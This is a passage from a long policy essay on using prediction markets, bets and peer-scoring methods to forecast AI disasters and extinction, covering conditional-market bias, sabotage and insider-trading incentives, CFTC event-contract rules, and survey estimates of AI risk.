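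Chen and colleagues also prove that a payment rule cannot give every expert an incentive to be honest if any option has no chance of selection. Two experts who disagree only about that option would expect the same payment for any given report, so no rule could make both of them tell the truth. According to *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021), the experts need not know each option's exact chance of selection, as long as they trust that it is above zero.

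The average cost of randomising decisions about safety policies could be modest. Suppose a licensing law would cut the chance of a major incident from 12% to 6%, and the incident would cost $100 billion. Rejecting the law at random 1% of the time would cost $60 million on average, while rejecting it because of a misleading market price would cost $6 billion. But if one option carried a serious risk of extinction, better forecasts would not justify even a 1% chance of choosing it.

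The payments to forecasters would be larger. With Hanson's logarithmic rule, a *b* of $10,000 and an opening price of 10 cents, the sponsor of an ordinary contract can lose at most about $23,000. The maximum loss rises to $2.3 million for an option with a 1% chance of selection, and to $23 million for one with a 0.1% chance. Traders' possible losses grow by the same factor, so they would need far more collateral.

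It is harder to make the promise to randomise believable. Chen and colleagues discuss a manager who must sometimes hire the slower of two developers to keep forecasters honest, and they call this "simply not credible behavior". A legislature would sometimes have to drop a law because of a random draw, even though it had just learned that the law would halve the risk of disaster. Forecasters who expect legislators to ignore the draw can again gain by lying.

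Hanson suggests a milder version, in which the government randomly rejects 5% of the proposals it would otherwise accept and never adopts one at random. In the licensing example, this would leave the price of the contract with the law at 16.5 cents and raise the price of the one without it only from 6.75 to 7.1 cents. If a coin instead decided 5% of all cases, adopting some proposals and rejecting others, the prices would be 15.3 cents with the law and 6.9 cents without it. The law would look helpful only if the coin decided more than half of all cases.

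The prices would be correct if bets counted only when the coin decided, but *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* points out that manipulating them would then be cheap. If the coin decided 1% of cases, a company could bet to push prices in its favour and influence officials in the other 99%, when it would get its stake back. The essay calculates that a firm seeking a government contract could afford to stake about 160 times the contract's value. Scaling payments as Chen and colleagues propose would remove most of this advantage, because the manipulator would lose much more in the rare cases when its bets counted.

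A government could avoid randomising by asking one expert to recommend a policy and paying according to the result. Chen and colleagues show that this can give the expert an incentive to recommend the option the government would prefer, but the government would not learn what everyone else knows.

### Money tied up in cancelled bets

Conditional contracts also worsen the problem of locked-up capital. Suppose the law has a 20% chance of passing for reasons unrelated to the danger, and the true chance of an incident is 6% with it and 12% without it. The exchange holds stakes for a year and pays no interest, while money elsewhere earns 4%. A trader who thinks the contract conditional on the law passing is overpriced can buy NO, but there is an 80% chance that the law will fail and the trader will only get the stake back. Buying NO is therefore expected to earn more than 4% only if YES costs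 more than about 22 cents. For an ordinary contract with the same 6% risk, that threshold would be 9.6 cents.

The contract without the law is much less likely to be cancelled, so informed traders would keep it between about 11 and 16 cents. The contract with the law could trade anywhere from 5 to 22 cents. So the law could look harmful even with no selection bias. If a contract counted only 1% of the time and its payouts were not scaled up, its price could reach 81 cents before traders had a reason to sell.

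The Manifold newsletter raises the same problem with a contract on war with Venezuela by 2030. The contract trades at 50% when it should trade at 80%, and it has an even chance of being cancelled. The bet would return 30% on average, more than five years of interest on savings at 4%, so the newsletter is too pessimistic in concluding that the bet is not worth making. Large pricing errors can still attract traders if the contract has a fair chance of not being cancelled.

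Hanson's way of splitting a dollar helps a little by letting a trader back two bets with the same money. The trader exchanges $1 for one asset that pays if the law passes and another that pays if it fails, then uses each to bet in its own market. The trader still has to wait for the bets to settle.

### Trials so far

In 2025, Optimism, an organisation that runs a blockchain network, compared a market with its Grants Council as ways to choose which projects receive grants. In a three-week contest that opened on 27 February, people used play tokens to forecast how much each project's deposits would grow if it received a grant, and the best forecasters won real cryptocurrency. Optimism's *Futarchy v1 Preliminary Findings* reports that the market and the council each chose five projects, and that each project received 100,000 OP, the network's own currency.

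After about three months, the market's choices had gained more deposits than the Council's. Optimism's *S7 Grants Council Impact Analysis* attributes the difference to a single project, Balancer & Beets, which the Council had narrowly ranked below its cutoff. The market's win could therefore be due to one lucky choice. A reply to *Futarchy v1 Preliminary Findings* notes that the market had predicted a gain of about $239 million, but the actual gain was about $31 million. A critic from the Council's side adds in *Season 8 Council and Board Mandate Guidance* that most of the growth came from changes in cryptocurrency prices.

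MetaDAO, a platform on the Solana blockchain, uses real money. Blockworks' *Futarchy needs ‘one great success’ to become Solana’s go-to governance model* explains that each proposal gets conditional "pass" and "fail" markets, where traders bet on how the decision would affect the price of a project's token. Galaxy's *The State of Onchain Futarchy* counts $2.26 million in total trading after the platform's relaunch in May 2024. One project, Sanctum, attracted 1,648 participants over four decisions, though some may have come because they expected giveaways. To deepen these markets, MetaDAO began in late 2025 moving some money into them from ordinary trading pools when a decision is due, according to Pine Analytics' *MetaDAO Q4 2025 Quarterly Report*. Trading still seems thin. DefiLlama lists only $356 in revenue from conditional markets for the unfinished fourth quarter of 2026, out of about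 $217,000 in total.

Token prices are also far easier to use as a target than AI incidents, because anyone can check them at any time. Even with token prices as the target, *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* describes ways for a proposer to push the "pass" price above the "fail" price without creating an equal amount of value, and concludes that human reviewers must screen proposals.

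Evidence of selection bias outside deliberate experiments is weak. In the mid-2000s, Ford ran conditional markets on whether customers would like a new car feature if the company tested it. Traders were too optimistic about features whose market prices were low or middling. *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* suggests they reasoned that Ford would test a feature only if it had some merit. But Ford never showed some of the features to customers and may have cancelled those bets, which could also explain why the prices were too high.

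## Profiting from disasters: sabotage, inside information and the law

A market on a disaster can make the disaster more likely. Some traders may be able to cause the event, some may know secrets about it, and others may care more about how officials respond to the price than about winning the bet. Their potential gain depends largely on market depth, which is how much a trader can buy before the price moves against them.

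### Paying someone to cause the event

Suppose a sponsor risks $1 million on a market that uses Hanson's logarithmic rule to forecast whether a particular power grid will fail this year, and YES opens at 1 cent. As in the earlier example, an honest researcher who finds that the true chance is 2% earns about $850 on average. A saboteur who is certain they can bring down the grid can spend $148,000 on YES shares, pushing the price to 50 cents. When the grid fails, the shares pay $998,000, for a profit of about $850,000, a thousand times what the researcher makes. If the sponsor raises *b* to pay for better research, both rewards rise in the same proportion.

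Defenders of these markets point out that few are nearly that deep. With *b* at $10,000, the same scheme would earn about $39,000, which is little for a crime that carries a long prison sentence. Criminals can also already use the stock market to profit from disasters. Morton Thiokol lost about $200 million in market value after the Challenger explosion, so someone who had sold 1% of its shares short would have made about $2 million.

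People occasionally try to profit from sabotage. In April 2017 a man bombed the team bus of the German football club Borussia Dortmund after buying put options on the club's shares. Put options gain value when a share price falls. Such cases are rare, and suspicious trades often turn out to be innocent. The commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001 looked into heavy purchases of put options on airlines just beforehand and found no link to the plotters. A saboteur who trades on a share price can't be sure that an attack will move it. Event contracts remove that uncertainty, because YES pays whenever the event happens.

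### Trading on a secret

Trading on inside information is probably more common than sabotage, since it requires no violence. Suppose an engineer at an AI company finds a flaw that has a 60% chance of causing a major incident. A contract on such an incident trades at 5 cents, and other traders offer 5,000 new YES shares at that price every day. Each share is worth 60 cents to her, so she makes an expected profit of $2,750 each day she stays silent and buys them all. After ten days she has spent $2,500 on shares worth $30,000 on average. If she then reports the flaw and the repair cuts the chance of an incident to 10%, her shares will be worth only $5,000, so the warning costs her $25,000. Someone who would never commit sabotage might still delay reporting a flaw for another week.

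The usual defence of insider trading is that it informs everybody else. If the engineer buys quickly, the price climbs from 5 cents towards 60, and the public gets a warning that the company might have kept to itself. But she makes more money by buying slowly, and outsiders then learn the least from the price. Traders who suspect they are trading against insiders will also post fewer offers.

The US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which supervises Kalshi, doubts that secret knowledge would improve prices on war and terrorism. In a rule proposed in June, the CFTC (2026) argues that the people who know most are usually not allowed to trade, so the price would reflect the views of people who know little. It would rather people with secret knowledge took it to the authorities. It also worries that foreign intelligence services would pursue officials for information they could trade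 on.

### Moving a price that others rely on

Prices become worth manipulating once somebody acts on them. In one proposal described earlier, a donor would release part of $100 million for AI security when the forecast probability of a major cyberattack reached 5%. Suppose the true chance is 1%, and someone who hopes to receive the money wants to push the price from 1 cent to 5 cents. In the market with the $1 million sponsor, they would have to spend about $9,000 on YES shares. Those shares would pay out about $3,600 on average, so the manipulator would expect to lose about $5,400.

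A developer that wanted to look safe before a vote on a licensing law could push the price down instead. Lowering it from 4 cents to 1 cent would tie up $301,000 in NO shares, but if the true chance is 4%, the expected loss is only about $5,600. The CFTC describes a similar scheme in which people planning to attack a particular place buy NO so that the authorities look elsewhere.

In a busy market, other traders have a good reason to bet against a manipulator. Hanson, Oprea and Porter tested this in a 2006 laboratory experiment by giving some participants an incentive to push prices in one direction. Prices stayed as accurate as before, because the other participants allowed for the bias. This result is encouraging for markets on elections and sports. In markets on rare disasters, the cost of tying up capital discourages traders from correcting prices, so few might bet against a manipulator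 who had pushed the price to several times the true chance.

### The Policy Analysis Market

The best-known attempt to use such prices in government ended before anyone made a trade. In 2003 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, was preparing the Policy Analysis Market. Traders would have bet on political stability, military activity and economic conditions in eight Middle Eastern countries, and on how American policy would affect them. Hanson helped design the market, which would have used combined bets like those in his example of troop movements and war.

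The project's website also showed a few more lurid possibilities, including the assassination of the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat. On 28 July, Senators Ron Wyden and Byron Dorgan denounced the plan as a betting parlour for terrorism. The Pentagon cancelled it the next day, and John Poindexter, who ran the DARPA office responsible, soon resigned.

Hanson answered that the market was mainly about broad political trends and that the planned stakes were too small to finance an attack. He later examined several hundred press articles about the affair and found that the better-informed ones were more favourable to the project, though he was not a neutral judge. *Designing Real Terrorism Futures* (2006), also by Hanson, considers how a market that did cover attacks might work, and treats sabotage, manipulation and the need to hide some prices from enemies as design problems.

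Keeping stakes small is a good way to address fears of sabotage, but it also limits what traders can earn from careful research. The cancellation left no evidence about whether the forecasts would have been accurate.

### Bets on the war with Iran

According to Bloomberg, people traded about $529 million in Polymarket contracts on when the United States would strike Iran. After the attack on 28 February 2026, the analytics firm Bubblemaps identified six accounts, most of them new, that had together made about $1.2 million by betting that the strike would happen by that date.

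This does not prove that the owners had inside information. The American military build-up was public, and with so many people betting on so many dates, some lucky guesses were bound to look suspicious. But prosecutors have brought charges in similar cases. In February Israel charged an army reservist and a civilian with using military secrets to bet on Polymarket. In April US prosecutors charged a soldier with making about $400,000 by betting on the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, an operation the soldier had allegedly helped to plan. Insiders may make little money in thinly traded markets, but some markets on wars attract heavier trading.

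Kalshi's $54 million contract on Ali Khamenei shows how hard it is to stop people from profiting from a killing. Kalshi settled at the last price before news of his death, but a trader who bought at 10 cents before rumours of an attack raised the price to 40 would still have collected 40 cents.

The CFTC's proposed rule would treat a contract on Maduro leaving office as a contract on assassination if it did not specify how he must leave, because an assassination would settle it. The exchange could avoid this by counting only exits such as electoral defeat, resignation or natural death. But an assassination might then pay people who held NO shares. An assassin who bought NO at 70 cents could still make 30 cents a share, unless the exchange cancelled the bets.

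### The law in December 2026

In 2010, Congress gave the CFTC the power to bar an event contract if it involves terrorism, assassination, war, gaming or an unlawful activity and the commission finds it contrary to the public interest. A 2011 regulation reads like an outright ban on contracts in all of these categories, though the CFTC says it has always applied the rule case by case.

According to *The CFTC Just Wrote the Prediction-Market Rulebook* (Gayed, 2026), the CFTC proposed a blanket ban on all five categories in May 2024 and withdrew it on 4 February 2026 under a new chairman. It then proposed a case-by-case test on 10 June and approved the final rule on 4 December. The rule takes effect 60 days after its official publication, so not before February 2027.

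The final rule bans no category automatically, but the CFTC expects to reject contracts that settle directly on war, terrorism or assassination "in the overwhelming majority of cases", according to EconoTimes' *CFTC Establishes 90-Day Review Process for Certain Event Contracts* (2026). An exchange can list a contract by certifying that it complies with the law. The CFTC then has ten days to open a review, which lasts up to 90 days unless the exchange agrees to extend it. The exchange can keep offering the contract unless the CFTC has ruled against it by then. Shaw (2026) argues in *The CFTC Is Tying Its Own Hands on Prediction Markets* that the commission is misapplying its statute and burdening itself with needless procedure.

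Both the June proposal and the final rule say that a contract "involves" an activity only if something that happens within that activity determines the payout. For example, the CFTC says that a contract on whether Iran starts a conflict in the Strait of Hormuz involves war. A contract on how much oil passes through the strait does not, even though a war would reduce the flow. Traders can therefore still profit from a war by betting on its economic effects, as they always could with oil futures.

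A separate regulation, Rule 180.1, forbids people to trade on confidential information in breach of a duty to whoever entrusted them with it. Mayer Brown (2026), a law firm, notes that the CFTC's enforcement staff issued an advisory on prediction markets in February, after an exchange closed two insider-trading cases against its own members. Insiders on US exchanges will become easier to trace. Tupikova (2026) reports in *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule* that a new reporting system, which starts on 29 January 2027, requires exchanges to collect data on traders' identities.

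These rules are easiest to enforce on exchanges registered with the CFTC, which are the ones the June proposal covers, as the Congressional Research Service's *CFTC Issues Proposed Rule Regarding Prediction Markets* (2026) explains. Polymarket, where traders use pseudonyms, took down its nuclear detonation contracts because of public anger. The CFTC considers the risk of driving traders to foreign markets a reason not to bar a contract.

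Other governments have mostly acted against the exchanges, regardless of what the bets are about. Polymarket had no gambling licence, so Singapore blocked it in January 2025 and Romania blacklisted it that October. Since 2019 Britain's Financial Conduct Authority has banned firms from selling binary options, which pay a fixed sum or nothing, to ordinary customers. However, licensed gambling companies can offer bets that work in much the same way.

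### Contracts on AI disasters and the people who know most

Some of the most useful contracts on AI would probably fail the American public-interest test. A contract on whether an AI-enabled cyberattack will cause over $1 billion in damage depends on a crime, and the CFTC considers it "highly likely" that contracts on federal crimes are against the public interest. If the attackers had political motives, the contract could also count as one on terrorism. The proposal's example is a politically motivated cyberattack that cuts off New York's electricity for more than a day.

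A contract on whether AI will kill at least 100 people looks more neutral, but terrorists could trigger it by using AI, so under the June proposal it would involve terrorism unless its terms excluded deliberate attacks. With that exclusion, the price would not reflect the risk of misuse, which is a large part of what people fear. Someone would also have to decide after each disaster whether it was deliberate, and the CFTC counts unclear settlement rules against a contract.

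Contracts on official decisions are more likely to be allowed. The CFTC accepts contracts on whether the government will tighten airport screening, even though terrorism might be the reason, so it should also accept contracts on whether the government will order a developer to withdraw a model. Contracts on broad statistics may also be allowed, since the proposal restricts contracts on overall crime rates much less than contracts on particular crimes. Contracts on yearly losses from cyberattacks could qualify for the same reason. They are also harder to sabotage, because one attacker or insider can usually change a national total only slightly.

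Other cases are hard to predict. The proposal says that a contract on whether Iran's uranium enrichment facilities remain functional involves war, because an attack could disable them. It is not obvious why a contract on the flow of oil through the strait is different, since an attack could stop that too. A contract on whether a large AI data centre stays online might or might not count as involving war.

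The law on inside knowledge is clearer for AI company staff. An employee who bets on unpublished safety tests in breach of a duty of confidentiality risks prosecution under Rule 180.1, and probably dismissal. OpenAI fired an employee in February 2026 for using confidential information to trade on prediction markets. The threat of these penalties removes the engineer's reason to delay her warning, but it also keeps some of the best-informed people out of the market. After the Challenger disaster, the stock market may have singled out Morton Thiokol so quickly because someone who knew about the seals was trading.

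An exchange listing AI contracts could borrow rules from the film-revenue futures that the CFTC approved in 2010. According to the CFTC, studios trading on their own films would have had to set up internal barriers and ban staff who compiled the revenue figures from trading. Large traders who controlled a film's release date or marketing budget would have had to report their decisions to the exchange. Congress outlawed the contracts before trading began, so nobody knows how well these rules would have worked.

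AI developers would need similar restrictions on their own trading. Rule 180.1 covers employees who misuse a company's secrets, but a company that trades on its own test results may not breach a duty to anyone. An exchange could bar developers from betting on incidents that involve their own models.

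## Forecasting extinction: bets and scores settled before the event

A forecaster who gets paid only if the world survives has no financial reason to predict extinction. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, gives the example of a manager who asks an expert how likely the company is to go bankrupt next quarter, and promises to pay for accuracy when the quarter ends. The expert will earn the most by answering zero, because the company can pay only if it survives, and in that case zero is the most accurate answer.

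Extinction markets on the play-money site Manifold have the same flaw. A reader commenting on some "AI doom markets" that Kendiukhov created there called them "mana-weighted polls", after Manifold's currency, mana. Users can buy YES to register an opinion, or in the hope of reselling to someone more worried, but they will never collect for being right. The price therefore depends on how many users want to express a view and how much mana they will spend on it. Doubters also gain influence over the price with time, since they win the worried users' mana whenever a deadline passes. They would win it even if the true risk had been 30%, because trading continues only if humanity survives.

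Some of Kendiukhov's other markets can pay whichever side is right. In one, traders bet on whether Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for warning that advanced AI will kill everyone, will ever claim to be more than 50% sure that this will happen within a year. But that market forecasts only what Yudkowsky will say. To forecast extinction itself, people have tried paying the worried side in advance, buying and selling places in a shelter, and rewarding forecasters for agreeing with each other.

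### Bets in which the doubter pays first

Suppose a doubter pays a worried person $1 today, and the worried person promises to repay *R* dollars after *T* years if the world survives. If the worried person puts the chance of extinction by then at *p*, the expected repayment is (1 − *p*) × *R*. A dollar today is worth (1 + *i*)^*T* dollars at the later date, where *i* is the worried person's yearly borrowing rate. The bet breaks even when the two are equal:

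(1 − *p*) × *R* = (1 + *i*)^*T*, so *p* = 1 − (1 + *i*)^*T* / *R*

If the borrowing rate is 4%, promising to repay double the money after three years makes sense only for someone who thinks the chance of extinction in those years is above about 44%. If the promise is to repay one and a half times the money, the threshold falls to 25%.

This calculation assumes that the bet is the only way to get the money. Someone who can borrow at 4% should do that instead, whatever they think about extinction. Neither the loan nor the bet is repaid if the world ends, and if it survives, the loan costs $1.12 and the bet costs $2. The threshold matters only for people who cannot borrow more, and for them *i* measures how much they prefer money now to money later.

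The best-known bet of this kind is between Yudkowsky and the economist Bryan Caplan, who paid Yudkowsky $100 in January 2017. Yudkowsky owes Caplan $200, adjusted for inflation, if "nonaligned" AI, meaning roughly AI outside human control, has not ended the world before 1 January 2030, Greenwich time. Caplan wins if any biological humans are still alive on the Earth's surface, or if somebody deliberately ends the world with an AI under their own control. A third party acceptable to both sides will settle ambiguities, and another price index can be used if the official one becomes unusable. Caplan's heirs can claim the money, and Yudkowsky's main heir must pay if the inheritance exceeds $200.

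At a borrowing rate of 4% above inflation, the break-even probability is about 17%. Yudkowsky said in a comment that the bet did not necessarily represent a strong opinion, so it doesn't show that he put the risk above 17%. He explained that he had lost two bets of several thousand dollars in 2016 while Caplan kept winning, and that he was half-jokingly trying to use Caplan's winning streak to save the world.

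Caplan's side of the bet also reveals little about how likely he thinks extinction is. He describes it mainly as a bet that real interest rates stay below 5.5%, because $100 saved at that rate would double by 2030 anyway. Extinction would make his savings as worthless as his winnings, so the risk of it does not affect whether the bet is a better investment than saving. Someone who put the chance of extinction at 30% could have taken the same side.

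A larger bet followed in 2024. Greg Colbourn thought AI able to match humans at most tasks was no more than five years away and about 90% likely to end in doom. Vasco Grilo put the yearly risk of human extinction at one in ten million. Grilo sent €10,000 to PauseAI, a campaign group that Colbourn supports. If Colbourn or any of his heirs are alive at the end of 2027, they owe Grilo, or an organisation of his choice, €20,000 adjusted for US inflation since April 2024.

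That amounts to borrowing at about 21% a year above inflation, and critics told Colbourn to take out a loan or give PauseAI his own money. He replied that banks had turned him down because his income was small and irregular. He could borrow against his cryptocurrency at about 10%, but the rate might rise, and he could lose the collateral if the currency's price fell. He also put the chance that he would never have to repay at about 50%, thought PauseAI could do far more good with the money in 2024 than in 2028, and wanted to show publicly that he was serious. The last two motives make the bet a poor measure of how likely he thought extinction was, since somebody who thought it much less likely might accept the same terms to help the campaign or gain publicity.

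Grilo's main risk was that Colbourn would not pay. He calculated that €10,000 in shares would grow to about €12,000 after inflation over the same period. The bet was therefore worthwhile if he could expect to receive at least 60% of the promised money, and he expected to receive 90%.

Collateral would protect the doubter, but it usually deprives the other bettor of the extra money to spend before the end. If Colbourn had locked up €20,000 to receive €10,000, he would have had less to spend than if he had never made the bet. A house is better collateral because the owner can still live in it. Colbourn was willing to pledge his, but he had heard that the contract probably wouldn't be enforceable. He also considered leaving money with a third party, whom both sides would have to trust, and using an automatic contract on a blockchain, which would require collateral worth much more than the debt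 in case cryptocurrency prices fell.

Without collateral, the doubter depends on the borrower's honesty and savings. One of Caplan's readers pointed out that the borrower's reliability may change as the evidence about AI changes. Someone who becomes convinced that the world will end in two years has little reason to save for a repayment due in the third year.

More bets would not necessarily make the terms more informative. If many doubters competed to offer bets, they would undercut each other until the repayment was close to that on an ordinary personal loan with the same risk of default. The terms would then add little to what loan rates already show about extinction.

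### Tickets to a shelter

In *Refuge Markets*, Hanson proposes trading tickets to a refuge, which would stay valuable until just before extinction. The refuge would be a shelter in a mine, stocked with food and power for years and always occupied by forty expert hunter-gatherers, ten technicians and thirty amateurs. It would open every six months for supplies and new residents. People could buy and sell tickets for the amateur places years in advance, and the tickets would cost more when a disaster seemed more likely.

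The price of a ticket would also depend on interest rates, how rich people were and whether they liked living in mines. Hanson's *Compare Refuge, Resort* therefore pairs each refuge with a nearby resort that is equally spartan but offers little protection. A sponsor would pay for a market maker that exchanges one kind of ticket for the other, and the number of resort tickets needed to buy a refuge ticket would indicate the danger. In simplified form,

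refuge price / resort price = 1 + *q* × *s* / *v*

where *q* is the chance of a disaster during the stay from which the refuge would save the ticket holder, *s* is the value of a place in the refuge if that happens, and *v* is the value of an uneventful stay. Suppose an uneventful week is worth $500, a place during a disaster is worth $1 million, and the chance of disaster that week is 1 in 10,000. A resort ticket then costs $500 and a refuge ticket $600, so the ratio is 1.2. If higher interest rates reduce both prices by a tenth, the ratio is still 1.2. If the danger doubles, it rises to 1.4.

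The ratio alone does not give the probability, because a ratio of 1.2 would also fit a danger of 1 in 100,000 if people valued a place at $10 million. The ratio is more useful for spotting changes in the probability, as long as the value people put on survival stays the same relative to an uneventful week underground.

Hanson added conditional tickets because he thought policymakers would learn more from how the danger depends on their decisions. A ticket might be valid only if, by a certain date, a government had started a geoengineering programme to cool the climate. The chance that the programme starts affects the prices of conditional refuge and resort tickets equally, so it cancels out of their ratio. If the ratio is lower with the programme than without it, traders expect less danger when the programme goes ahead. As in other conditional markets, selection bias could make the programme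 look dangerous even if it helped.

Some ticket holders would fail to reach the refuge in time, so Hanson would sell several tickets for each place, ranked by priority, and add up their prices. A lower-priority ticket gains value when the holder of a better one may not arrive. Ticket prices at shelters of different strengths could show how large a disaster traders expected. The costs seem manageable, at least for small shelters. The shelter in Hanson's example costs $2 million and keeps 36 people alive for four years, or less than $14,000 per person per year.

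One reader objected that if the United States and Russia were about to break off relations, powerful people would confiscate the tickets. Hanson answers that prices remain useful if there is a substantial chance that the refuge will honour its tickets, and that policy comparisons go wrong only if this chance depends on the policy. That seems a fair defence for geoengineering, but it is weaker for the reader's example, because confiscation would be most likely in the crises whose risk the tickets are supposed to measure, so their prices would understate the danger.

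For extinction, the larger problem is *s*. If nobody in the refuge would survive, a place there adds no value and the ratio is 1, however likely the disaster is. Fox notes in *Bets on an Extreme Future* that the tickets work only where shelters help, holders have time to reach them and people still honour the tickets. A pandemic might meet those conditions, but an AI that had permanently taken control of the world could open the mine at any time.

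Fox suggests betting instead on how people will bet later, when they are closer to the event and know more. A related idea from the discussion of Fox's essay is to name 20 younger people whose judgment both sides respect and bet on the opinions they will give in 2040. Such a bet can pay out before anyone knows the truth, but it rewards predicting opinions rather than the event itself.

### Scoring people against each other

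The simplest such method pays two people if they give the same answer, which discourages them from using knowledge they don't expect the other to share. Lehmann gives the example of a picture of an Iberian lynx. A player who recognises the species but doubts that the other player will should write "lynx". People who know something unusual about AI would likewise leave it out of their answers.

The Bayesian Truth Serum, which the psychologist Dražen Prelec published in 2004, is an attempt to reward unusual knowledge. Respondents choose an answer from a list and also predict what share of the others will choose each answer. A person who chooses answer *k* scores

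ln(*x*ₖ / *ȳ*ₖ) + Σ *x*ⱼ ln(*y*ⱼ / *x*ⱼ)

where *x*ⱼ is the share of people who actually choose answer *j*, *y*ⱼ is this person's prediction of that share, *ȳ*ₖ is the geometric average of everybody's predictions for answer *k*, and Σ adds up all the answers. The first part rewards answers that are more common than people predicted. The second is zero for a perfect prediction of the shares and negative for any other.

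Suppose people are asked whether the risk of extinction from AI this century is above 5%. Everyone predicts that 20% will say yes, but 30% do. Those who said yes score ln(0.3/0.2), or 0.41, on the first part, and those who said no score ln(0.7/0.8), or −0.13. Everyone loses 0.03 on the second part because their prediction was wrong.

In theory, respondents do best by answering honestly because their own opinions are evidence of what others think. Someone who has studied the question and concluded that the risk is high will expect more people to agree than the average respondent expects, so they should expect "yes" to be surprisingly common. This argument assumes that there are many respondents, that they started with the same beliefs and draw the same conclusions from the same evidence, and that the others are honest too. Lehmann notes that respondents can often earn as much or more by agreeing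 on a false answer.

In most experiments with the truth serum, researchers told people that honesty would maximise their reward, so the experiments did not test the formula itself. Lehmann calls this the "intimidation method" and finds that it works. In one experiment, people said they would give 77% of their earnings to charity when the question was hypothetical, and 47% when they were also told that honest answers paid best. People who gave real money gave 44%. In a test of a related method, peer prediction, online players were paid according to how their reports matched those of other players. They soon learned to coordinate on false reports, and people paid a fixed wage were more truthful. Lehmann reviewed more than 25 such methods and does not yet recommend any for use in policy.

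*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) describes a method that divides skilled forecasters into separate teams and rewards each forecaster for coming close to the other team's median. If forecasters expect each other to work hard and be accurate, the best way to predict that median is to work out the truth.

Karger and colleagues tested this by asking 1,284 people ten questions on topics such as the weather, oil prices and COVID-19 cases a few weeks ahead. Some could win $100 for accuracy and others for matching a panel of superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. A control group could win the money only by lottery. On the main measure, the first two groups were almost equally accurate, and both clearly beat the control group. When Karger and colleagues also counted how well people judged their own uncertainty, those rewarded for accuracy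 did slightly better.

The superforecasters in this experiment were competing to predict real outcomes that soon became known, so people trying to match them had good reason to expect their forecasts to be close to the truth. That reason is weaker for human extinction, which nobody has a record of predicting.

In a second study, two teams of a dozen forecasters estimated how various policies would affect American deaths from COVID-19, and reached similar conclusions. Karger and colleagues told them to assume that the government adopted each policy immediately and that everything else stayed the same. This avoids the selection bias of conditional markets, which must wait for a government to make a real decision.

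Reciprocal scoring can also reward a lazy consensus. Karger and colleagues imagine three forecasters who must say how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. They win the prize if they all say zero, if they all copy 100 million from a quick search, or if they all build serious models and arrive at 500 million. One forecaster who is known to work hard whatever the others do can be enough to rule out the first two outcomes. Forecasters also have a reason to use information that the other team will probably find. If each of 50 people on that team has an independent 10% chance of finding it, the chance that they all miss it is only 0.5%. But outsiders may have almost no chance of finding an unpublished safety test at an AI company, so a forecaster who knows about the test may have little reason to use it.

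Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, extend the idea to a market. Forecasters arrive one at a time, see all the earlier forecasts and give their own probability. After each forecast there is a fixed chance, perhaps 5%, that the market ends. The last few people receive a flat fee, and everybody else receives a payment that depends on whether they moved the forecast closer to the final one. A forecaster who raises the probability from *q* to *q*′ receives

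*b* × [*r* ln(*q*′/*q*) + (1 − *r*) ln((1 − *q*′)/(1 − *q*))]

where *r* is the final forecast and *b* sets the size of the stakes. This is Hanson's logarithmic rule with the final forecast in place of the outcome. If *b* is $10,000, a person who raises the estimate from 5% to 10% makes $356 if the market ends at 12%, and loses $167 if it ends back at 5%.

The final forecaster has seen everyone else's forecasts and should know the most. The flat fee goes to people so near the end that they might gain by misleading the last forecaster. If everyone repeats the opening number, nobody whose payment depends on the final forecast earns anything, so copying earns less than it does when forecasters are paid simply for agreeing. The proof that honesty is an equilibrium again assumes that forecasters share starting beliefs and that, given the truth, their evidence is independent. People who have all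 read the same few papers about AI do not meet the independence condition, and the market forecast could give one argument repeated twenty times the weight of twenty separate arguments.

### What forecasters have said about AI

The largest attempt to apply these ideas to extinction was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, it brought together superforecasters and experts on the dangers. Participants forecast the risks, predicted each other's forecasts and had an incentive to persuade each other. The median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. The two groups' forecasts did not converge after months of debate that ran to millions of words.

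*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that people who were good at predicting others' answers gave much lower estimates of the chance of extinction from all causes. Among superforecasters, the best fifth at predicting others put it at 0.4% and the worst fifth at 7%. Among experts, the figures were 1.1% and 32%. The suggested explanation is that the best predictors understood their opponents' arguments better. But people tend to assume that others think as they do, and most participants gave low estimates, so anyone with an unusually high estimate would tend to predict the others badly, whether or not the estimate was right.

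Since 2022, AI has advanced faster than both superforecasters and experts expected. The superforecasters' median date for an AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad was 2035, and it happened in 2025. Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute* reports that, for AI advances that have since occurred, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% and experts 24.6%. These figures leave out predicted advances that did not occur, so anyone who gave every advance a high probability would look accurate. Underestimating the speed of AI matters for the extinction forecasts, because superforecasters more than quadrupled theirs when they assumed that AI would reach human level by 2070. The experts' higher probabilities for these advances do not show that they were right about what happens after AI reaches human level.

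More recent estimates cover different outcomes and different people:

| Who answered | When | Outcome | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters in the tournament | 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts in the tournament | 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 3% |
| 1,321 AI researchers | 2023 | Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment from AI, no deadline | 5% |
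| 59 people at a summit on existential risk | February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100 | 25% |
| Experts on a standing AI panel | May–June 2026 | AI catastrophe that kills over 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | 2% if AI progress is slow, 10% if rapid |

The panel's figures, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), are the newest, but they mostly concern a catastrophe that humanity would survive. The tournament asked about the same kind of catastrophe in 2022, when the median forecasts were 12% for AI experts and about 2% for superforecasters. So the new figures give no clear sign that experts have become more worried, though the panel includes economists and policy specialists as well as AI researchers.

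Much of the variation in the table could come from who chose to answer. People who attend a summit on existential risk are likely to think the risk is high. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys of AI researchers may attract those who expect the most from the field, and that rewording a question can substantially change the answers. A median also doesn't show how much respondents disagree. In 2023, the middle 90% of the AI researchers' answers ranged from 0 to 70%.

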